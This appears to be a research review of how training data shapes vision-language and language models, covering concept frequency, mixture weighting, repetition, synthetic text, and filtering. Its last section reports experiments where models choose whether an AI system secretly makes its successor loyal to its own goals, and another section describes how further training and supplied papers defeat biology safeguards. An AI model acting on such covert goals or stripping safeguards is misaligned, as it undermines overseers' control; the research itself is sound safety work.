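Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models are more accurate on common concepts only because those concepts have more training images that resemble the test images. They removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a collection of 200 million and used models trained on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially but was still higher for more common concepts. The same relation held for a collection of 30 million computer-generated images with a different mix of concepts.

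More than two thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the collections. The same concepts tended to be rare throughout, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between concept frequencies in different collections. Adding another web collection may therefore not help much with rare concepts, even if it comes from a different website.

The "Let It Wag!" test covers 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for larger models. Some of the gap may reflect difficulty rather than rarity, because a tropical kingbird is hard to tell from similar birds.

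*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) found the same relation between concept frequency and performance in models trained on LAION's 400 million images. Rebalancing the data seems to help. A model shown rare concepts more often did better on them than a standard model that saw twice as many training examples, and accuracy on common concepts hardly changed.

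### Familiar objects in unfamiliar combinations

In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP models don't need to see every combination of objects in training. The models picked the photograph that matched a caption about as well when no training example contained all the objects in the caption as when some did. Otherwise the need for examples would be far greater, since no collection can include every combination.

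The frequencies of the individual objects predicted success. Wiedemer and colleagues combined them using a geometric mean, which for objects with 100 and 10,000 training examples is √(100 × 10,000), or 1,000. Doubling either number raises the mean by the same factor, but doubling the number for the rarer object takes only 100 more examples, which favours collecting examples of rare objects over common ones.

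Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, reached a less optimistic conclusion. They measured how often two words share a caption, compared with chance, and generated 200,000 images that each showed an ImageNet object with something else. CLIP's accuracy on the ImageNet object was 14 points lower for the least associated 5% of pairs than for the most associated 5%. The gap shrank only from 14.8 points for the smallest of four models to 13.4 for the largest.

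Image generators might draw unusual pairs badly, so Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of other objects onto real photographs. The gap was still 10 points. Training on edited photographs cut the gap to 1 point on new edited photographs, but hardly changed it on the generated images.

The difference between the two tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. In the study by Wiedemer and colleagues, the caption named all the objects, so recognising any of them helped to find the photograph, and a match anywhere in the top ten counted as a success. In the other study, the second object distracted from the right answer. A model may be able to recognise both objects and still give the wrong answer when they appear together.

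*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) varied the amount and the diversity of training data separately. Training on more distinct combinations of visual concepts improved accuracy on new combinations, while increasing the amount of data alone did not.

### Tests at a larger scale

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models on 100 billion image-text pairs, about 250 times as many as CLIP was trained on. They compared these models with others trained on a random tenth of the pairs, repeating that tenth ten times to keep the amount of training equal.

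The extra data made no significant difference on standard tests. ImageNet error, for instance, fell only from 25.6% to 24.9%. The gains were larger on tests of cultural diversity. One model's accuracy at identifying where Dollar Street photographs were taken rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. But the largest model's error in recognising the household items in those photographs fell by only about one point.

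The smaller collection was a random sample of the larger one, so the extra data could add examples where coverage was thin but could not supply what the crawl had missed. Filtering can also undo the benefit of the extra data. Wang and colleagues used CLIP, a common tool for improving quality, to select 5 billion pairs whose images and text matched well, and the selection lost some of the cultural diversity.

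Captions create another gap, because people leave out what seems obvious or unimportant. According to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), the word "black" appears in 3.2% of LAION's captions, but only about 0.2% of the data help a model learn about time, through phrases such as "before a game". Such phrases are also harder to learn from, since the moments before a game and before an exam look very different.

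There is less evidence about commercial models, whose training data are usually secret. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model Qwen2.5-VL were better at recognising emotions whose names are more common in books. The link held in both English and Chinese. Word counts from books are a rough substitute for counts from the training data, so this is weak evidence that an emotion's frequency in the training data affects how well models recognise it.

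*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that web-trained models can generalise beyond their data. Older tests used blur and noise, which are common in web images, so *LAION-C* introduced six artificial distortions that should be very rare online, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiny pictures of other things. Most models did much worse than on the older tests, but the best matched or beat the best of 19 human participants. The objects were familiar, so the result shows that models can handle new distortions but not whether they can handle new objects.

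In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) joined an image network to a language model with 7 billion parameters and trained the combination to describe pictures. They removed certain objects from the paired images and text used for this training, although both parts had already learned those objects separately. The combined model named the objects in 21.5% of test pictures, against 87.3% with the full data. For a much smaller model, the figures were 1.2% and 84.0%. The model therefore needed examples that linked pictures of an object to text about it, even when separate sources of pictures and text both covered that object.

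## How are sources weighted when a language model is trained?

Developers either weight sources by a simple rule, such as in proportion to size, or train small models on many mixtures and use the results to choose weights for the large model. Weights tuned this way clearly improve scores on the kinds of tasks they were tuned for, but there is much less evidence on whether they help with other uses.

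Most of a language model's training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. Each source's mixture weight is its share of the tokens used in pretraining.

### What goes into the collection

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six language models released with their training data. The team trained four of them on the same 22 trillion tokens. The human-written text comes mostly from web crawls, and the rest comes from smaller collections of Wikipedia articles, old books, scientific papers, court documents, patents and question-and-answer sites. The team counts these smaller collections as web text too.

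The team considered three mixtures:

| Kind of text | Web-heavy | Maths-heavy | Instruction-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 36.8% | 24.5% | 23.0% |
| Computer code | 13.4% | 11.5% | 10.0% |
| Machine-written programming tasks and solutions | 11.6% | 14.0% | 9.9% |
| Maths problems with worked reasoning | 12.7% | 23.9% | 20.0% |
| Instructions with answers | 4.1% | 8.6% | 13.1% |
| Machine-written planning, reasoning and games | 16.4% | 12.5% | 19.0% |
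| Languages other than English | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

It chose the web-heavy mixture, then moved about four percentage points from web text to maths and other languages. About 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens are machine-written.

Other open mixtures contain far more web text. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares four, and the one with the least web text is 76.9% web text, 12.6% academic PDFs, 7.1% code and 3.4% maths.

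### The validation set decides which uses count

Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey of the field, state the problem in two steps. Let θ(w) be the model that results from training on the mixture Σ wᵢPᵢ. The best weights are then

w* = the w that minimises L_val(θ(w))

where L_val is the model's loss on a validation set, which is text or test questions kept out of training. Solving this exactly would take a complete training run for every candidate w, so all practical methods are approximations.

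The validation set stands in for everything users will do with the model. Suppose each source only helps the model to predict its own kind of text, and the loss on each kind falls in proportion to n^(−γ), where n is the number of tokens from that source. If vᵢ is the share of the validation set that resembles source i, the best weight for that source is proportional to

vᵢ^(1/(1+γ))

With γ = 0.5, a validation set split 90:10 between two kinds of text gives weights of 81% and 19%. If each source helps only with its own kind of text, a source that resembles nothing in the validation set gets a weight of zero, however much users need it. In practice, training on one source can also help with text from another, so such a source may get some weight, but only to the extent that it improves performance on the validation set.

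In practice, too, the best mixture depends on the test. The K2 Team predicted how a model with 31 billion parameters would score on 13 tests after training on each mixture. The web-heavy mixture had the highest predicted score on 11 of them, but the maths-heavy one had the highest on the two hardest maths tests, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), adding more machine-written documents kept improving perplexity on two collections of ordinary text, while scores on most question-answering tests peaked and then fell.

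### Rules that need no extra training

Proportional sampling weights each source by its size. Small sources therefore have little influence, but no source has to repeat if the training run is shorter than the whole collection. Uniform sampling gives every source the same weight, so a small source may repeat many times.

Temperature sampling is a compromise between the two. If pᵢ is a source's share of the collection, its weight is

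wᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature T of 1 gives proportional sampling, and a very high T gives almost uniform sampling. Developers mostly use temperature sampling for multilingual models, such as XLM-R and mT5, which both used a T of 3.33.

Suppose three sources hold 900, 90 and 10 billion tokens, and the training run is 500 billion tokens long:

| Source | Share of the collection | Weight at T = 3.33 | Tokens read | Times read |
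|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 90% | 57% | 284 billion | 0.3 |
| Medium | 9% | 28% | 142 billion | 1.6 |
| Small | 1% | 15% | 74 billion | 7.4 |

Training goes through the smallest source about seven times and leaves out two thirds of the largest one. With uniform sampling, it would go through the smallest source about 17 times.

UniMax, another rule, spreads the tokens across sources as evenly as possible but limits the number of passes over each source. With a limit of four passes, the small source supplies 40 billion tokens and the other two supply 230 billion each, for weights of 8%, 46% and 46%.

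None of these rules depends on what a source contains, so two sources of the same size get the same weight, even if one is an encyclopedia and the other is advertising.

### DoReMi

DoReMi uses small models to find the weights. It adapts group DRO, the method that shifts weight towards the groups with the highest loss, in four steps:

1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way.
2. Train a second small model, and regularly compare its loss on each source with the reference model's. The difference is the excess loss.
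3. Give more weight to the sources with the highest excess loss, and continue training.
4. Average the weights over the whole run, and use the result to train the large model.

DoReMi subtracts the reference model's loss because some text is hard for any model to predict. If the second model has a loss of 3.00 on patents and 1.50 on code, ordinary group DRO would give more weight to patents. But if the reference model's losses are 2.95 and 1.30, the excess is 0.05 for patents and 0.20 for code, so DoReMi gives more weight to code, where there is more left to learn.

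DoReMi is designed to avoid poor performance on any source in the training data, and it doesn't need a separate validation set. The developer's list of sources therefore determines which uses of the model it takes into account.

A related method, DoGE, lets the developer choose a target. It gives more weight to sources whose training updates would also reduce the loss on that target. With either method, the developer has to repeat the procedure when the list of sources changes.

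### Regression on many small models

RegMix treats the choice of source weights as a prediction problem. It trained 512 small proxy models, each on a different mixture of 17 sources, and fitted a regression that predicts a model's loss from the weights. It then searched for the weights with the lowest predicted loss.

The method assumes that mixtures rank in the same order for small and large models. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) tested this during the development of the open language model Olmo 3, by training small proxy models and models with 1 billion parameters on the same mixtures. The two sets of rankings correlated at about 0.9 when the proxies had 15 million parameters or more, but at only 0.73 when they had 1 million.

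They also found that the number of proxy models needed grew in proportion to the number of sources. Three models per source plus three more were enough, which comes to 75 for 24 sources. Earlier work had assumed that the number would grow with the square of the number of sources.

The shape of the regression mattered as well. RegMix uses decision trees, which can fit almost any pattern but needed more than 118 runs to fit well here. With 75 runs or more, the best predictions came from a simple formula known as a mixing law:

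Lᵢ(w) = cᵢ + aᵢ × exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼwⱼ)

Lᵢ is the loss on test i, and cᵢ is the part of that loss that no mixture can remove. A negative tᵢⱼ means that more text from source j reduces the loss on that test. For example, suppose c is 2, a is 1, and t is −3 for code and 0 for everything else. The loss is then 3.00 with no code, 2.74 with 10% code and 2.55 with 20%, so the second 10% helps less than the first.

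The sources' shares of the training data must add up to one, so a larger share for code means a smaller share for at least one other source. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) therefore applies statistical methods for recipes, where the ingredients' proportions have the same constraint.

Some newer methods adjust the weights during the large model's own training run. One, ADO, estimates how quickly the loss on each source is falling and takes more text from the sources where another example would help most. This avoids the proxy runs, but the signals it uses must need little compute, because they are calculated throughout training.

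### A good mixture for a small model may be wrong for a large one

The K2 Team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on each of its three mixtures. The instruction-heavy mixture had the highest average score over the 13 tests, at 40.5, and the web-heavy one had the lowest, at 36.6.

The team then trained 33 smaller models on each mixture, varying the model size and the amount of data, and extrapolated their losses to the planned full-size runs. At 31 billion parameters, the predicted order reversed, with scores of 57.4 for the web-heavy mixture, 56.7 for the maths-heavy one and 55.1 for the instruction-heavy one.

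The team's explanation is that maths problems and instructions improve a small model quickly but soon add little, while a larger model can keep learning from the variety of web text. This is plausible, but the reversal is still only a prediction, because the full-size models all used versions of the web-heavy mixture. The prediction also extrapolates to about 20 times the largest model size and about 340 times the largest token count in the fit.

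Not every formula allows for such a reversal. The simpler of two laws that Shukor and colleagues proposed is

loss = E(w) + a × N^(−α) + b × P^(−β)

where N is the number of training tokens and P the number of parameters. The weights affect only the first term, so the best mixture is the same at every size. Their more complex law lets a, b, α and β depend on the weights too, so the best mixture can change with size, but it takes more training runs to fit.

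### How repetition misleads small experiments

Small experiments can also produce the wrong result because they are short. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) combined FineWeb web text with WikiText, a 117-million-token set of good Wikipedia articles. They looked for the mixture with the lowest loss on new WikiText articles after training on 3.74 billion tokens.

For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best mixture was 85% web text and 15% WikiText. In runs one sixteenth as long, the best of the same mixtures had no web text, so choosing a mixture from the shorter runs would have set the web share 85 percentage points too low.

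The reason is how often the model reads WikiText. If h is WikiText's weight, T the length of the run and n the size of WikiText, the number of times is

r = hT/n

The short training run goes through WikiText twice if the model is trained on nothing else, which does no harm. The full run would go through it 32 times, and the model would largely memorise it. At the best weight of 15%, the full run goes through WikiText about five times.

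The solution is to shrink WikiText in proportion to the run. If the short run uses a sixteenth of the articles, T and n fall by the same factor, so r stays the same for any given weight. With this change, the error fell to 0.10.

Zhou and colleagues also tried runs of up to about half the full length, and extrapolated from the results:

| Parameters | Shortest runs, repetition not matched | Shortest runs, matched | Four lengths, not matched | Four lengths, matched |
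|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 757 million | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1.17 billion | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Matching repetition therefore mainly saves money. For any one mixture, the shortest run uses about 6% as many tokens as the full run, while runs of all four lengths together use 94%. With all four runs, the ordinary method was as good as matching repetition for the two smaller models and better for the largest.

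Matching made the prediction worse for the smallest model. That model did best with about 24 passes over WikiText in the full run, and a sixteenth of WikiText probably contained too little distinct text for it to learn from.

The results were similar when medical abstracts replaced WikiText, with matching reducing the largest model's error from 0.70 to 0.15. One round of short runs was no longer enough when WikiText, medical abstracts and web text were all combined. For the 757-million-parameter model, the estimate from that round was 85% web text, but the best share was 65%. A second round at twice the length corrected the estimate.

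All these optima depend on the validation set, which contained only the small, carefully chosen sources. If Zhou and colleagues had included web pages in it, the best share of web text would presumably have been higher.

### How often can a model reread scarce text?

A common rule of thumb is that a model can be trained on the same text about four times before repetition starts to waste computing time. The rule comes from experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023, in which all the training text was repeated.

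Scarce text can be repeated much more often if the rest of the mixture is new. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models with 101 to 805 million parameters. In the main experiments, they mixed a limited amount of German text with unlimited English text and measured the loss on new German text. The best number of repetitions rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. French, Swahili and mathematical text gave similar results.

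They model the value of repeated text with a formula for effective data. Reading D tokens r times is worth

D × (1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁)))

new tokens, where r₁ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If r₁ is 10, reading a source four times is worth 3.6 times its size in new text, 20 times is worth 9.5, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 11. The English text never repeats, so it continues to count in full.

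The best weights can be very small. With 50 million tokens of German, the best weight for German was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for a model with 539 million parameters. Larger models memorise repeated text sooner, so they did best with fewer repetitions, but they still reached a lower loss than smaller models.

This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that about five repetitions worked best for their largest models. The length of training probably explains much of the difference. Sedova and colleagues trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, while the largest model in the WikiText experiment was trained on about three.

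Sometimes a team can avoid repetition by accepting slightly worse text. Sedova and colleagues scored web pages for quality and trained models on different selections. After 30 billion training tokens, the loss was 2.80 with the top 1% of pages, which had to be repeated many times, and 2.33 with a selection extending down to the top 10%. In shorter runs, a selection extending only to the top 5% did best. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, cite other experiments in which even unfiltered text eventually gave better results than filtered text because the filtered text had been repeated too often.

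Ignoring repetition when choosing weights wastes training tokens. Sedova and colleagues used several formulas to choose the weights and compared the results with the best weights they found by trial. A formula that counted repeated text as new typically wasted 88% of the training tokens, meaning the best weights would have reached the same loss with 12% as many. Their own formula typically wasted 26%, which is far better but still leaves a lot of room for improvement.

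### Machine-written text as a source

Developers can also generate more text with a language model. The K2 Team did this to add kinds of text that are rare on the web, including step-by-step solutions to 250 million maths problems. The team didn't check most of the answers, arguing that most steps in a solution are sound even when the answer is wrong.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, tested a more common approach, in which a model rewrites existing web pages. They had small models turn pages into maths problems, lists of questions and answers, tables or tutorials. They then trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on the rewritten text, either alone or in equal parts with original web text:

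| Rewritten as | Average score, rewritten text only | Average score, half original text |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The best collection of ordinary web text scored 13.77. Mixing in original text clearly helped in three of the four cases, but the difference for maths problems was smaller than the usual variation between training runs. When Niklaus and colleagues varied the share of rewritten text from 10% to 90%, scores were highest between 60% and 80%.

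*Continually self-improving AI* found that the optimal share of machine-written text was much lower, about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25% for one with 6 billion. The two studies generated their text differently and used different tests, so neither study's results are a general recommendation.

The average scores also combine gains on some tests with losses on others. In a comparison using another rewriting model, pages rewritten as tables raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test, by almost 19 points over ordinary web text. They lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 9.25 to 7.66. Part of the gain may come from rewritten pages looking like test questions. A developer who validated only on reading tests would give this text too much weight for a general-purpose model.

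The rewriting model didn't need to be large. Models trained on text from a 1-billion-parameter rewriter scored 15.31, against 14.76 for a 27-billion-parameter one. Variety in the text seemed to matter more. Qwen 3 followed the instructions for writing maths problems perfectly, but 115 of its 1,000 outputs began with the same introduction. SmolLM2 completed only 68% of its solutions, but it almost never repeated an opening, and models trained on its text performed better.

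### Model collapse

Model collapse is a loss of quality and variety that can occur when models learn from the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in 2024 by training each new version of a language model on text generated by the previous one.

One cause is that rare kinds of text disappear by chance. Suppose one document in 1,000 is about a rare disease, and each new model learns from 1,000 documents written by the previous one. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or 37%. If that happens, the new model never learns about the disease and can't write about it for the next model.

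The severity of model collapse depends on how much of the original text is kept. In Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, keeping a tenth of the original data made the decline much smaller. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed later in 2024 that the error stays bounded if each generation adds its output to all the earlier data instead of replacing it. The evidence for collapse is therefore strong when machine-written text repeatedly replaces the original, but much weaker for the mixtures that developers normally use.

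Niklaus and colleagues mention collapse as a reason to keep original text, but they don't test for it. They rewrote human-written pages once, and even the models trained only on rewritten text worked reasonably well. A model that keeps rewriting new pages also gets outside information from them, unlike a model trained on its own output.

Keeping original text in the mixture requires knowing which text is original. This is harder for recent web crawls, which may already contain unlabelled machine-written pages.

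### Do tuned mixtures beat simple rules on other tasks?

Chen, Murray and colleagues provide good evidence that tuning source weights helps on the tasks a developer tunes for. They chose weights for 64 sources and trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. It did 11.6% better on average than a model trained with proportional weights. A model trained on their best mixture matched the proportional one in about a third as many training steps.

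Tuning the mixture saves more computing than it uses. By their rule, 64 sources require 195 proxy runs, each training a model with 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens. Together these runs take roughly 18% as much computing as the large run, while the best mixture saved two thirds. For a larger model, the proxy runs would be a smaller share of the total.

But the gain is an average over maths, code and question-answering tasks, the same kinds of task that guided the choice of weights. When Chen, Murray and colleagues relaxed a limit on repeating text, the share of text about software development rose and the share of literature fell. Literature had apparently got much of its weight only because the text more useful for those tasks had run out. Someone who wants the model to discuss novels might prefer the proportional mixture.

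Even for the chosen tasks, the weights with the best predicted score did worse in the large model than weights that a penalty had kept closer to proportional, presumably because the search had favoured weights whose scores the regression overestimated. In their survey, Chen, Miao and colleagues likewise describe uniform and proportional sampling as strong baselines, and warn that a mixture tuned for one model or set of sources often fails to carry over to another.

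Tuning the mixture may also matter less than finding better text. The K2 Team predicted that its best and worst mixtures would differ by only about two points at full size, and it says that its largest gains came from new and varied data.

Matlin and colleagues propose a fairer way to compare methods for choosing data. Developers would test the methods on new text and new types of task, and allow each the same total amount of computation, including what it uses to find the weights. In the *Olmix* experiments, the regressions were accurate for mixtures that were not used to fit them. This is evidence that a mixing law can predict the effect of new weights, but it does not show whether those weights suit new tasks.

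## What changes in a language model's behaviour when a source is left out?

When a source is left out, a language model doesn't learn the facts found only in that source, and it picks them up slowly in further training. The effect on how the model behaves is harder to predict. Leaving out toxic text makes a model less toxic at first, but can make the remaining toxicity harder to remove. Leaving out text about AI can change how a model behaves as an AI assistant.

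Researchers measure these effects by training comparable models with and without some of the text. This is expensive, so most of the models below have between 1 and 7 billion parameters, and many comparisons use a single training run per dataset.

### Removing one domain at a time

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They trained some on the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and other text. They divided the Pile into nine domains and left out one domain at a time. They then trained each model to answer questions and tested it on 27 sets of questions. The table shows six of the nine removals.

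| Domain removed | Share of the Pile | Change in average score | Biomedical questions | Academic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8% | −4.6% | −5.9% |
| Books | 7% | −2.7% | 0.0% | −1.6% |
| OpenWeb, a smaller web collection | 7% | −1.4% | −1.0% | +0.6% |
| PubMed, biomedical papers | 15% | −1.2% | −5.8% | −1.5% |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.9% |
| Other academic papers | 13% | +0.2% | −0.9% | +2.2% |

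Removing PubMed lowered scores on biomedical questions more than removing any other source did. But removing the other academic papers didn't lower scores on academic questions, while removing Common Crawl lowered them by 5.9%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that web pages and books already cover many academic topics, so removing a source doesn't always remove its content from the training data.

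Small differences in the table may be noise. For instance, the model trained without PubMed did 3.9% better on questions about books, for no obvious reason.

The age of the text matters too. Longpre and colleagues trained four models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then fine-tuned each one (trained it further on examples of a particular task) and tested it on news, tweets and scientific papers from different years. Models did worse the further their pretraining text was from the test year, even after fine-tuning on examples from the right period. A one-year gap in the pretraining text lowered performance about a seventh as much as a one-year gap in the fine-tuning examples. The effect of the pretraining gap was clear in models with 1.5 billion parameters but not in those with 20 million.

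### Filters that remove more than intended

Filters can have unexpected effects because text that differs in one respect usually differs in others. Longpre and colleagues scored the quality of web pages by their similarity to Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites, which is a common method. Removing the lowest-scoring 9% of pages raised the average question-answering score by 2.5%, despite the smaller training set. But scores on questions about books fell by 2.2%, and a stricter filter that removed over half the text lowered them by 6.7%.

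The quality filter also made models produce more toxic text, meaning text that an automatic classifier rates as insulting, obscene or threatening. This may be because the books in the Pile score high on both quality and profanity. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing the *highest*-quality pages also increased toxicity.

Filtering out toxic pages made models less toxic, but also worse at recognising toxic text. The strictest toxicity filter removed 39% of the pages and lowered question-answering scores by 2.7%, though part of that loss may come from having less text. The models that were best at recognising toxicity were trained on data from which the least toxic pages had been removed. A company training a model to moderate a forum may therefore need text that it would leave out when training a children's tutor.

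### Removing hazardous biology

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further and remove safeguards that the developer added at the end of training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether removing dangerous knowledge from the pretraining text gives more lasting protection. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter removed the 8–9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. They repeated some of the remaining text so that every model was trained on the same amount.

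O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about relatively harmless facts related to biological weapons. Each question has four possible answers, but always picking the longest one gives a score of 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer correctly from the options alone. They also used a version that never showed the models the options side by side, and on it the filtered models did no better than chance. They found no loss from filtering on tests of general knowledge, common sense or reading.

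The filtered models still answered well when each question came with a summary of a relevant biology paper. The filter had removed facts from the models' memory but not their ability to use those facts, so it offers little protection if a model can find the same papers through a search tool.

### Is the knowledge absent or only suppressed?

A model that gives wrong answers may lack the knowledge or may have it but fail to express it. Further training can help to tell these apart. If the correct answers return after training on unrelated text, the model must already have had the knowledge.

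O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful topics. Before any further training, the two methods protected about equally well. The researchers then trained the models on WikiText, the set of Wikipedia articles used in the repetition experiments described earlier. Circuit breaking had suppressed the harmful knowledge, and this training quickly brought it back. The filtered models' scores did not change, because filtering had largely prevented them from learning the knowledge.

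O'Brien and colleagues next trained the models on hazardous biology text. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models still hadn't caught up with unfiltered ones, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. But 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the models' pretraining data, and someone with more text could presumably teach them more. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle would be getting good text, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. None of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplying the relevant papers.

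Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that the size of the pieces a filter removes also matters. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered it from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One filter removed whole documents, and the other hid only the medical words and phrases, including those in documents about other subjects.

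At the largest size, an unfiltered model would need only about a 30th as much computing to predict medical text as well as the model with filtered documents, and less than a 7,000th as much to match the one with filtered words. Both gaps widened with model size. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams but showed no clear loss outside medicine and biology. These results fit the PubMed experiment, where removing one source left medical text in all the others.

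Word filtering also made the medical knowledge harder to restore than document filtering did. Rathi and Radford compared both with unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose a topic. Restoring the knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after word filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering as after unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues had found a much larger advantage for document filtering. They deliberately set their filter to remove too much rather than too little, which may explain part of the difference, but the models and topics also differed.

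### Why it can help to keep toxic text

Developers still commonly filter out offensive text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing "not safe for work" content and personal data before pretraining. This is reasonable if people will use the model straight after pretraining, but most models go through further training first.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what happens after that further training. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on the same clean web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which finds the direction in a model's internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text, then shifts the activity towards the harmless side as the model writes.

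| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity score, clean text only | Toxicity score, 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan text started out more toxic than the model trained without it, but ended up less toxic after every treatment. The strong-steering row exaggerates the benefit, because steering also made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. In a fairer comparison, between settings that did similar damage to general ability, toxicity was still much lower with 4chan text (8.2) than without it (19.8). With ordinary fine-tuning, the difference was too small to matter much.

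Li and colleagues attribute the result to how networks store concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If toxic text is rare, the network has few bad examples to contrast with good ones. The direction for toxicity then overlaps heavily with others, and steering the model away from it disturbs unrelated abilities. In a tiny artificial network, the overlap shrank as the researchers added examples of the rare pattern. In the larger models, simple classifiers detected toxicity from internal activity slightly more accurately when the training text included 4chan.

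*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that cleaning the training text itself substantially reduced toxicity, with little effect on other tasks and slightly worse writing. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' results, since they also found that clean text gives a less toxic model before any treatment. It remains unclear which model is less toxic after the developer's later training. In Li and colleagues' experiments, toxicity after steering was lowest when about 10% of the training text was toxic and rose again beyond that, but the best share may differ for larger models.

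Removing toxic text makes a model's behaviour harder to control, but removing medical text does not always do so. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions while answering others. The model trained with medical words hidden refused held-out health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused anything else. The model trained with the document filter did much worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model trained with hidden words recognises medical vocabulary easily because it is unfamiliar. The filtered models were indeed poor at distinguishing between medical topics, such as neurology and infectious disease. Insults, however, mostly consist of ordinary words, so a model needs examples to tell abuse from harmless uses.

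O'Brien and colleagues propose more broadly that filtering is effective against precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training text. They suggest it is not effective against general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, because these need no special facts. The experiments so far fit this rule but cover only a few topics.

### Text about AI

Pretraining text includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about AI systems that deceive their makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects how a model behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and gave them thousands of scenarios, each with an acceptable and a harmful action. In one, an AI system designing its successor could secretly make the new system loyal to the old one's goals.

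For one model, the researchers used a list of terms to find and remove training documents that mentioned AI or evil non-human minds. This removed about 9% of documents. For two other models, they kept everything and added machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly. They based these documents on only some of the test scenarios.

| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, scenarios used for the documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
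|---|---|---|
| Everything | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would take the harmful action 50% of the time, so the ordinary model had only a slight preference for the acceptable one. Removing text about AI strengthened that preference, but adding good examples strengthened it much more. The added stories often described an AI system considering the harmful action and explaining why it chose differently, a contrast the filtered text lacked.

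The difference persisted after fine-tuning and training on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on text about bad behaviour also ended up behaving better than the ordinary one. This resembles the 4chan result, and Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation. Adding good examples lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 0.49 to between 0.45 and 0.47, but there was only one run per dataset, so some of that drop may be due to chance.

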